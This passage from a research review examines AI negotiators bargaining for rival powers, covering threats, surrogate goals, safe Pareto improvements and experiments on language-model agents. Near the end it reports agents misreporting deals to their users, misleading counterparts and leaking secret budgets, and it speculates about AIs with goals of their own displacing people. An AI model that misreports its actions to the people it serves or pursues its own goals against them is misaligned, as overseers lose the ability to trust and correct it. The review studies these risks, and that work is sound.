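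The blocs would also have to bargain over what the joint AI should want. Suppose it maximises the sum of their two valuations. If a hybrid use of resources is worth 0.8 per unit to each bloc, the joint AI chooses it, because it adds 1.6 per unit to the sum and the other uses add only 1.1. Without the hybrid, every division of the 100 units adds up to 110, so the joint AI has no reason to prefer one to another. If A's values then counted even slightly more than B's, it would use all 100 units for A. The blocs would therefore have to write a division into the joint AI's goals, and they could disagree about it as they would about a treaty. Each might also misstate its values before the merger, for instance by claiming to like the hybrid less than it does.

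Merging also requires goals that someone can write down and combine. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* points out that AI systems increasingly seem unlikely to have such explicit goals, in which case they could merge no more easily than humans. Human control is another obstacle, because an AI whose owners can shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that nobody can stop. The joint AI would have to be one or the other.

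A merger of all the powers would also end the multipolar world, leaving no rival that could correct the joint AI's mistakes.

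## Whether threats would destroy what bargaining gains

Unless the blocs merge, each keeps the means to harm the other, and its negotiator can threaten to use them to get a better deal. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe such threats as a serious danger to their hopes for trade. They imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources for something he considers worthless. Unlike a trade, the threat will probably leave Bob thinking the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether he gives in or refuses.

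This test needs care when both sides want the same resources, because A would be better off without B even in peace. One can instead imagine that B doesn't exist but A still has only its own 50 units, which are worth 50 to it. Peaceful division is better for A, because it is worth 55. The other side's purpose matters too. Coase's cattle-raiser is trading if he asks for payment to give up a profitable steer, but extorting if he buys a steer only so that the farmer will pay him to remove it. Both steers eat the same crops, so the farmer may not know which kind of offer he faces. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann considers it quite difficult to make an AI system distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade.

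### A threat between the two blocs

Suppose that after a peaceful division, B demands some of A's resources and threatens to spend 2 of its own 50 units on something A hates if A refuses. Each of those units would do 30 points of harm by A's values. If B carries out the threat, A gets 50 from its own units, 4.8 from B's other 48 units and −60 from the harm, for a total of −5.2. B gets 53 instead of 55. By spending 2% of all resources, B has destroyed more than the peace was worth to A and left A worse off than under open rivalry or even B's rule. About 1.5 units would be enough to cancel the 44 points A gained from peace.

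The result depends on each unit being able to do a lot of harm. If each unit did only 1 point of harm, equal to the good A gets from one of its own units, A would still have 52.8.

A also loses if it gives in. The threat lowers A's disagreement point from 55 to −5.2 but B's only from 55 to 53. The Nash bargaining solution then gives A 25.9 and B 84.1, and A hands over about 32 of its 50 units. *Surrogate goals and private information* describes the general case. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) lets T stand for the harm to the target, C for the cost to the threatener and α for the threat's credibility, between 0 and 1. The threat moves the disagreement point by α × (−T, −C), and the Nash solution is then a payment of

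R = α × (T − C) ÷ 2.

Here T is 60.2 and C is 2, so A loses 29.1 points to a fully credible threat and half as much to a half-credible one. If A gives in, neither bloc wastes any resources, so the outcome is still Pareto-efficient, but the share A loses has risen from 45% to 74%.

### Why anyone would carry out a threat

Once A has refused, B loses 2 points by carrying out the threat and gains nothing from A. If B cared only about this dispute and could still change its mind, A could safely ignore the threat. But B may have other rivals watching whether it keeps its word. It may also have bound itself in advance to make the threat believable, as in a commitment race.

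AI systems might acquire such commitments without anyone choosing them. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an AI could learn to punish offers it considers unfair because this worked against other agents in training, or because it imitates humans who do the same.

The two sides may also misjudge each other. A loses 29.1 points if it gives in and 60.2 if B carries out the threat. Looking only at this dispute, A should give in if it thinks B is more than 48% likely to act. If B has committed itself to carrying out the threat but A puts the chance at 40%, A will refuse and both will lose. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks even very capable AIs could make this mistake, because their initial beliefs about rivals might depend on random settings at the start of training, and a rival's past behaviour may fit several theories about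 what it will do next.

Shared moral values don't guarantee that rivals will avoid catastrophe either. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet governments would at least have agreed that total nuclear war would be a moral catastrophe. They came close to one anyway, although each would probably have considered even complete surrender better than such a war.

### How the damage depends on values

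Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether trade could still lead to a mostly great future if executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of future resources. They count a future as mostly great if it is at least half as good as the best feasible one. The answer depends largely on whether value is bounded and how heavily harms weigh. It also depends on whether goods and harms are added together before any limit applies, or are limited separately.

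Suppose a future contains 1,000 units of good and 10 of harm, and x units are worth x ÷ (x + 1), which can never exceed 1. Subtracting the harm from the good first leaves 990 units, which are worth 0.999, so the future is almost perfect. Applying the formula to the good and the harm separately gives 0.999 for the good minus 0.909 for the harm, or 0.09, so the same future has lost 91% of its possible value.

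| Limit on good | How goods and harms count | Weight of harms | Outcome with some executed threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Jointly | Not very heavy | Mostly great future likely |
| Bounded | Jointly | Heavy | Mostly great future unlikely |
| Bounded | Separately | Limited, but able to cancel all the good | Probably worth zero at most |
| Bounded | Separately | Unlimited, or with a limit far beyond that on good | Probably worse than nothing |
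| Unbounded | Either way | Not very heavy | Uncertain, and unlikely unless others' values are unusually compatible |
| Unbounded | Either way | Heavy | Mostly great future unlikely |

If nobody carried out such threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill would expect trade to fall short only on the unbounded views. Threats therefore change the outlook most for people with bounded values, who could otherwise be content with a modest share of the resources. For those who count goods and harms separately, it changes from very good to worthless or worse.

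These results are judgements about broad types of view, not calculations. Little public research on threats exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth. They add that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. They conclude that preventing such threats is worth a great deal of effort.

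### How likely the worst outcomes are

Dawn Drescher, who considered astronomical suffering far worse than the 90% loss in the poll by Brazilek and colleagues, gave no probability for it. Any number would be hard to defend because no past conflict involved powers able to create suffering on the scale of galaxies. Near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis show both that leaders can come close to disaster and that they can step back. An estimate would have to consider whether anyone can produce such harm with few resources, how often powers would threaten it and how often targets would refuse to give in.

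People also disagree enormously about how much a given probability matters. If the best future is worth 1 and the worst −10,000, as on one of the earlier views, a one-in-10,000 chance of the worst cancels the value of the best. If the worst is −1, the same chance cancels only a ten-thousandth of that value. Drescher can therefore consider these outcomes unlikely and still reasonably care about them more than anything else in the poll.

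### Refusing to give in, and outlawing extortion

A could vow never to give in to threats. If B believed the vow before committing itself to a threat, it would have nothing to gain by threatening. But some threateners will not believe the vow or will have already committed themselves. If B carries out every threat that A refuses, A loses 60.2 points each time it refuses, compared with 29.1 if it gives in. The vow then benefits A only if it prevents more than about 52% of the threats A would otherwise face.

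Baumann raises the further objection that such a vow takes something away from threateners, who might punish A by attacking what it really cares about, to discourage others from making similar vows. Baumann does not consider this objection decisive, and thinks such vows might prove valuable. A must also recognise threats correctly, or it will refuse tough but honest offers that would have benefited it.

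The powers could also outlaw extortion, but they would have to enforce the ban themselves, and Moorhouse and MacAskill are not convinced that such a system would be both stable and acceptable to all sides.

In the example, suppose only one bloc will be able to make threats, and one threat in ten ends in refusal and harm. The threatener can expect about 81 points and the target about 23, for an average of 52. If neither bloc knows which it will be, both gain from a ban, because peace gives each 55 points. Once B knows it will be the threatener, it would lose 26 points under a ban. The best time to negotiate a ban, as with an arms agreement, is therefore before either side has an advantage to give up.

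### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to assume that threats will happen and try to make them harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann published the idea the following year and coined the term "surrogate goal".

In Baumann's example, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across ever exists. Bob can now threaten to make such a sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, the only result is a useless sphere.

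Few people could change their goals like this, but developers might build such a goal into an AI. In the two-bloc example, A could make its negotiator treat each unit B spent on some harmless structure as 30 points of harm. If the negotiator refused and B built the structure, A would have 54.8 points by its real values instead of −5.2. If the negotiator gave in, A would still have only 25.9, because the surrogate goal removes the harm from executed threats but doesn't stop extortion.

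For the new goal to work, B must believe that A's negotiator really has it, but A has a reason to hide a goal that invites threats. The goal must not distract the negotiator from its ordinary work, so Baumann chose something that almost never occurs naturally. It also should not change how attractive threats are. By the formula above, if B lost 1 unit by building the harmless structure instead of 2, A would have to concede half a point more. If B lost more by building it than by doing the real harm, B might go back to threatening the real harm. These losses can change with technology, and Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that at least one side will usually be unsure how attractive the different threats are.

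In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive harmless one. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount. A model with the surrogate goal should be equally likely to give in to either threat.

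Simply explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better, and about equally well. One was to train the model further on examples. The other used three separate prompts. The model first checked whether the threat was a harmless substitute, then rewrote it as the ordinary threat it stood for, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects, for instance in a separate set of 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat.

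The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old, so newer models may well do better. But it tested only the target's behavior, not whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and choose the harmless threat.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each appoints a representative, who can either demand the desert with an army or only defend the country's existing territory. If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

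The countries do not know what their representatives will do, but they can agree on new instructions. The representatives must leave the armies at home and send only the countries' leaders to make demands. They must also treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war, for instance because their pay depends on it. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands.

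| What the representatives do | Result with armies (Aliceland, Bobbesia) | Result with leaders only |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country can lose from the change, and both gain whenever the representatives would have gone to war. In the equilibrium where both representatives behave alike, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen. The new instructions raise each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. The countries can see that the change is safe without knowing these odds or agreeing on who deserves the desert. Each country's instructions apply only if the other gives the same ones, because otherwise one could send its army against an undefended neighbour.

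The same method could apply to threats. In a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that, if the talks fail, each will try to take over without using the device. They could also simulate a war and abide by the result.

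### Would rivals agree to them?

The main difficulty is that protection can encourage aggression. In the desert game, a country that expects clashes to be harmless gains a point by demanding the desert, whatever the other country does. If both demand it, each still gets 1. But a country that has appointed a more aggressive representative to make such demands may later face a rival that never signed the agreement, and then the result is war. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects rivals to take part only if this does not encourage the other side to demand more. It has not settled exactly how to define or check this condition.

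*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a way to keep clashes costly. In its version of Chicken, two drivers get 3 each if both swerve, 5 and 1 if only one does, and −9 each if neither does. They agree to write down their choices instead of driving. If both write "dare", they take a safe outcome worth 6 in total but must pay an outsider 24, which leaves them as badly off as a crash would. The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance. If each driver dares one time in six, as in the equilibrium where both behave alike, that right is worth two thirds of a point. Selling it raises the drivers' average combined score from 5⅓ to 6, the most they could get.

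Because a clash is as bad for the drivers as before, they have no new reason to dare. The scheme needs an outsider who can collect the payment, and there would be no outsider if two powers owned everything between them. Separate groups of players could instead exchange the rights to collect these payments with each other. For threats of extreme suffering, the payment would also have to be as bad for the powers as the harm it replaced, and they may own nothing valuable enough.

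Rivals may also disagree about which safe improvement to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a country can still benefit by accepting whichever one the other side proposes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on random two-player games, 50,000 of each size. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements much more common and more valuable, but it generally made agreeing on one harder.

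In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) partly solve this problem for programs that read each other's code. Each program works out what would happen if both sides bargained as usual. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player expects to do at least as well with such a program as without one. Each is then sure to get at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome that is worst for it.

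For the two blocs, this guarantee is modest. A's worst efficient outcome is B's rule, worth 10, so the guarantee rules out −5.2 but still allows A to lose 90% of its optimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that their method cannot always guarantee more. The guarantee requires that each side can read the other's code exactly and does not expect punishment for offering to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that this transparency might also make aggressive commitments more believable and therefore more tempting.

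The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their developers could rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached. The developer would have to trust the AI to judge, unsupervised, whether the exception applied.

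## How well today's AI agents bargain

AI systems have to manage ordinary bargains before they negotiate over doomsday devices. Researchers have tested how AI agents bargain over second-hand goods, supply contracts and the division of small sums of money. As with the two blocs, the results that matter are how much of the possible joint gain the agents capture and how they divide it.

### A market without human traders

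Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. The company's model, Claude, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat service, without consulting anyone. Afterwards the employees met and handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

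Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets were real, and the employees learned which market it was only after completing a survey on all four. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

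Nobody knows what share of the possible gain these deals captured, because Anthropic did not work out the best possible set of trades. The employees seemed fairly happy, rating the average deal as about equally fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they could still have missed better trades, and one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

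It is easier to study how buyers and sellers divided the gain, because the same goods were on sale in all four markets. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Some of the overall price difference may come from Opus finding better opportunities, since the agents chose their own trading partners.

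Employees with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. Deals made by Opus and Haiku got almost identical fairness ratings, 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Instructions to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Sellers who wanted an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which explains nearly all of the gap. Buyers who wanted an aggressive agent paid no less than other buyers. With only 69 participants, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest effect.

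### How much of the possible gain agents capture

To measure missed gains, researchers need a game with a known best outcome. Qian, Zhu and colleagues designed one for *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026). Three players trade coloured chips, each starting with ten of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Each player proposes three trades per game, which the others can accept or refuse.

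The researchers recruited 216 people, who kept their winnings, and then gave the same starting positions to language models and to a program written for this game. The program is Bayesian, meaning it assigns probabilities to how much the other players might value their chips and updates those probabilities whenever someone accepts or refuses a trade. Each kind of player traded only with its own kind. The table gives the average gain as a share of the most the group could have gained without leaving anyone worse off.

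| Players | 2 colours | 3 colours | 4 colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian program | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The benchmark assumes that everyone's values are known, so private information would probably keep even ideal bargainers below 100%. But the program shows that the humans and GPT-4o failed to gain a good deal of value that was attainable.

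GPT-4o did about as well as the humans but traded differently. In the three-colour game, the average accepted trade earned its proposer $0.44 when GPT-4o proposed it, $1.21 when a human did and $3.17 when the program did. GPT-4o tended to offer more chips than it asked for, and the other copies usually accepted. These early trades sometimes used up chips that GPT-4o could have traded on better terms later. Both language models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

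In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested newer models in a harder negotiation. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they don't agree within ten rounds. Across all versions of the experiment, Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

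In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the combined profit the two sides could have made with full information. Stronger models did better.

| Negotiators | Deals reached | Share of possible profit | Share after the cost of delay | Deals that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 100% | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
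| Middle models | 99.9% | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium play | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

Under the game's rules, each round of delay shrinks each side's profit by a fixed percentage, between 10% and 60% depending on the version. Perfectly rational players would need 1.25 rounds on average, while the agents took almost three. Liang and Xu treat the loss as a stress test, because AI agents can exchange offers within seconds and a real firm would seldom lose a third of its profit to delay. For great powers, delay could matter more if they kept arming while their agents negotiated.

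These results do not contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which applies only when the two sides are unsure whether a trade is worthwhile. Here, both sides know that a product that costs $30 and sells for $60 is worth trading, whatever the demand.

Three parties can be much harder to satisfy than two. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three copies of a language model each represent a group and try to get it as many points as possible. One representative asks for a plan, another chooses a single plan to put to a vote, and any of the three can veto it. In one game, a failed vote would give the groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second group's representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first group's representative proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second group would have received 33 points instead of 42, and its representative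 vetoed the plan. All three groups ended up with fewer points than the requested plan would have given them.

With Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B playing every role, the groups agreed on a plan that benefited all three in only 6 of 60 games, although two of the four available plans would have done so in every game. The voters approved every offer that helped all three groups, and the representative whose group would lose vetoed every other offer. The proposer, however, kept choosing plans that could not pass. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of successful games rose to 31, about as many as if the proposer had picked plans at random. Always putting the requested plan to a vote would have offered all three groups a gain in all 60 games.

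In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, majority votes passed 15 of 24 offers in games where the groups' interests conflicted, and all 15 left one group worse off. When all three groups had to agree, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone. Sovereign powers are closer to the unanimous case, since each can refuse to sign. Both models are well behind today's best, and a stronger proposer might anticipate the vetoes without help.

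### Who gets the gain

In the supply-chain experiment, the profit split depended on which company made the models. When two copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer got an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu do not know why. The prompts were the same, so the difference probably comes from training.

They also paired the strongest models from different companies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 67% of the profit as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got only 27% as a seller, although it had captured almost all of the possible profit when it negotiated with itself. Skill at reaching efficient deals therefore does not guarantee a large share of the profit. When both models came from the same company, the stronger one did have an advantage. GPT-5.2 kept 65% when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which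 kept only 48% when selling to GPT-5.2.

The agents also divided profits more evenly than theory predicts. In one version, each round of delay cost the buyer 60% of its profit and the seller only 10%. In equilibrium, the buyer should get about 13% of the profit, but the AI buyers got 40%. When the seller was the impatient one, the buyer should have got 91% but got 71%. Even so, the delay costs affected the division more than the strength of the model did. A principal can change these costs by writing a different number in the prompt, which may work better than telling the agent to be tough, as some Anthropic employees did.

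*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* is a larger comparison, covering more than 5,000 games and 30 models, which divided items, agreed on a shared budget or bargained over a treaty. Its results suggest that more capable models reach deals with a larger total gain, but also take a larger share from weaker opponents. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurs within the range of models available at the time. Gaps in capability were less disruptive in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably get it a better deal. Liang and Xu likewise found that extra reasoning made GPT-5.2 faster without changing its share.

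An inflexible opponent can exploit some models. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had nine language models and several simpler programs divide items that each side valued differently. They then treated the choice of negotiator as a game and looked for its equilibria. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, both now old, gave the best combination of total value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. If newer models share this weakness, a power could profit from sending a simple, inflexible program to negotiate.

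All of these games offer some joint gain. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) removes that gain to study only how agents divide money. One agent holds $100 and has instructions to keep as much as it reasonably can. The other tries to persuade it to give money to a cause, without threats or deception. Fifteen agents played both roles against each other in 1,049 games. The holders kept about 79% of the money on average, and in nearly half of the games they gave nothing.

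Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in how much it gave away, while which agent asked explained only 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. Agents that refused the first request usually lost the least. Half the appeals concerned one person in need and half a group, but this made practically no difference to the amounts given.

Training greatly affected how well agents defended the money. After Sadab and colleagues trained a small model on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant persuades someone, the share of its money it gave away rose from 12% to 84%. The training data contained almost no examples of refusing a request. Training another small model on examples of successful refusal cut the share it gave away from 95% to 1%. A developer who trains a negotiator to be more persuasive could therefore accidentally make it much more likely to give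 in.

### Broken limits and misleading reports

A negotiator can also harm its own side by accepting a deal it should refuse. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), AI agents haggle over real products such as cars, electronics and houses. The buyer has a budget, and the seller knows roughly what the product cost. In some trials, the researchers set the budget below that cost, so the agents should have walked away.

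Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B model went over its budget in 12% of cases and sold below cost in 8%, compared with 2.7% and 0.5% for OpenAI's o3. Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the listed retail price. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions to keep it secret unless necessary. Other buyers kept asking for discounts after the seller had named a final price, until the negotiation ran out of rounds.

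Weak agents cost their owners money even when they stayed within their limits. Weaker buyers paid 1–2% more, and weaker sellers earned 7–14% less, than when two copies of the strong model DeepSeek-R1 negotiated with each other. Zhu and colleagues found that the choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer, similar to how the holder mattered in the $100 game.

All of these models are old, and the problem of accepting bad deals seems to have shrunk quickly. In the supply-chain experiment, 97% of the deals that lost money for one side involved one of the three weakest models. The worst was GPT-4o mini, which took part in such deals 36% of the time. Models trained to reason before answering almost never took part in them.

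*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether keeping a person involved would prevent the remaining mistakes, using 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games with eight fairly recent models. In one condition, each agent received a written description of what its user wanted and then negotiated alone. In the other, one side had a user, played by another language model, who could answer questions and had to approve the final deal. The same model negotiated for both sides.

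When a side had a user present, its payout rose by 13.7% on average. The agents made more offers, usually made smaller concessions and more often presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand. The payout rose by 36% in a simple sale and by 26% in the division of $100. In these two games, one side's gain from a better price or split comes from the other side. The user made no significant difference in the two games where the parties divide several kinds of goods and can both gain by giving each side the goods it values most. Pan and colleagues do not report what share of the joint gain the agents captured, but their results suggest that the user mostly changed how the gain was divided.

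The agents also became less honest. In 13% of the runs with a user, the agent misreported the negotiation to them, for instance by stating the wrong offer or leaving out an important alternative. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 46% of runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.3%. The share of agents that misled or improperly pressured the other side roughly doubled, from 2.6% to 5.5%, but this did not get them better deals.

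Much of this behaviour appeared even when the user replied to every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". Payouts did not increase with a passive user, but the agent still misled or improperly pressured the user in 8.6% of runs. In one run, the agent promised to make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". Human approval is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems if the approver relies on the agent's account of the deal.

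### What carries over to great powers

The most encouraging result for rival powers is that strong models come close to the best joint outcome when they know what each outcome is worth. In the two-bloc example, peace gives each bloc 44 points more than rivalry. If their negotiators captured 98.9% of that gain, as the strongest models did in the supply-chain experiment, each bloc would get 54.5 points instead of 55. Even if they captured only 62%, as GPT-4o did in the three-colour chip game, each would get 38, more than three times what it gets from rivalry. If the powers could enforce their deals, bargaining better than current models would therefore add fairly little. It also wouldn't reduce the 45 points of mismatch unless the agents found a hybrid use of the resources.

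But in these experiments, once the agents agreed, the researchers carried out the deal or recorded the points, so no agent could take the payment and keep the goods. Nor could an agent gain power during the talks and then demand new terms. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence on Fearon's commitment problems.

The experiments also left out force. In the supply-chain experiment, a failed negotiation gave both sides zero, and neither could change that beforehand by buying weapons. In the $100 game, the holder could refuse every request without risk because the other agent could not retaliate. Sadab and colleagues expect the holder to matter less when the other side has more leverage. A power that always refused the first request might do well against a rival that could only persuade, but very badly against an armed one.

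An arms race is a different kind of game, and researchers have hardly tested AI agents on it. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, found none on Tullock contests, the standard model of wasteful competition. In the games studied, the models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. In an arms race between two rivals, agents that cooperated could avoid nearly all of the waste, but agents that played the equilibrium exactly would still waste half of the prize, hardly less than the people in Millner and Pratt's experiment.

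Instructions may decide which of these happens. In a repeated bidding game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the equilibrium is far from the outcome with the highest total payoff. The researchers told the agents to signal cooperation with low bids, match an opponent who did the same and punish one who took advantage. Over successive runs of ten rounds each, the agents lowered their bids and eventually settled on the highest-payoff outcome. This shows that language models can carry out a cooperative strategy when told to. A great power would still have to know that its rival's agent had similar instructions and that the rival would not change them later.

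Most of these experiments also used models from a single developer on both sides, and often copies of the same model. Such agents may agree easily because they share an idea of what a reasonable offer is. The best evidence on separately trained agents comes from Liang and Xu, who paired the strongest OpenAI, Google and Alibaba models. These pairs reached a deal in all 1,440 negotiations. This counts somewhat against the Center on Long-Term Risk's worry that AIs with different standards of fairness would fail to agree. But the agents had made no binding commitments, and any profitable deal was better for them than none.

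Even that perfect record would not show that the agents are reliable enough to negotiate in a nuclear crisis. Agents that failed in one negotiation out of a thousand would still have a 24% chance of reaching 1,440 agreements in a row. One failed negotiation between great powers could start a war, a far greater loss than the profit two firms forgo when they miss a supply contract.

The stakes in these experiments were small. Higher stakes should make agents more reliable but might make agreement harder to reach. Unlike an office worker selling a bike, a government would choose its agent carefully, test it for months, have other systems check each offer and read the full record of the talks, so budget errors and false reports should be much rarer. But it would have more reason to train the agent to exploit its opponent. The even splits in the supply-chain experiment depended on agents that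 did not fully use their advantages. A power that learned its negotiator was giving a weaker rival 40% when theory predicted 13% would probably retrain it, and might then find it harder to reach agreement.

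## Whose interests the negotiators would serve

An AI negotiator gets its principal what the principal wants, which helps everyone else only if the principal wants something good. A power that retrains its negotiator to take more from a weak rival is using it as intended. In the discussion under the poll by Brazilek and colleagues, Ozzie Gooen followed the idea of AI negotiators by asking who would control the worlds that have them. Most people might have loyal agents, a few leaders might command the best ones, or the AI systems might pursue goals of their own.

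### Three cases of control

If most people have loyal agents, billions of people have a say. They can offer money, work and votes, and they can threaten to strike, emigrate or vote a government out. Their agents could find deals that prevent much of the waste. Almost every moral view would have someone to bargain for it, so moral trade could also reduce the mismatch.

If a few states, companies or leaders command the best agents, they bargain mainly with each other. They can offer territory, technology and computing power, and they can threaten war. They don't want to lose their own resources, so they could still agree to avoid most of the waste. But they don't have to consider how everyone else would like to use the resources they save.

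AI systems with goals of their own could offer and threaten the same things. People would take part only while they had something the AIs needed, such as control of power stations, or could still shut the AIs down. A reader of Seb Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute's blog remarked that the main problem for chimpanzees is that humans do not share their goals, rather than high transaction costs.

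The two-bloc example can show how much this matters. So far, each bloc has had one set of values. Suppose instead that A's leader decides alone, and that A's citizens value a unit used in the leader's way at 0.2 and a unit used in B's way at 0.1. Or suppose that AIs run both blocs, and the citizens value each unit at 0.01, whatever the AIs do with it.

| Who controls the blocs | Value of rivalry to A's citizens | Value of peace to A's citizens | Lost share after peace |
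|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, through loyal agents | 11 | 55 | 45% |
| Leaders with their own aims | 3 | 15 | 85% |
| AIs with their own goals | 0.2 | 1 | 99% |

Peace is worth five times as much as rivalry in every row, so the negotiators do their job equally well in each. But the citizens recover only 12 points out of 100 when the negotiators serve the leaders, and less than one point when they serve the AIs.

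A real country could combine these cases. Its citizens might have loyal agents for shopping and renting, while its president alone instructs the agent that negotiates over weapons.

### Misread wishes and borrowed agents

Even an agent that tries to be loyal can misunderstand its principal. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two causes: people cannot fully describe what they want, and agents can misinterpret what people do say. Small errors matter more when a decision involves many considerations.

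In the two-bloc example, the best deal was a hybrid use of resources worth 0.8 per unit to each side. If A's negotiator believes this but the hybrid is worth only 0.5 per unit to A, the deal gives A 50 points instead of the 55 it would get from dividing the resources, and the negotiator would still report a great success. An agent therefore also has to know when to ask its principal, although a principal who has to answer every question saves little effort by having an agent.

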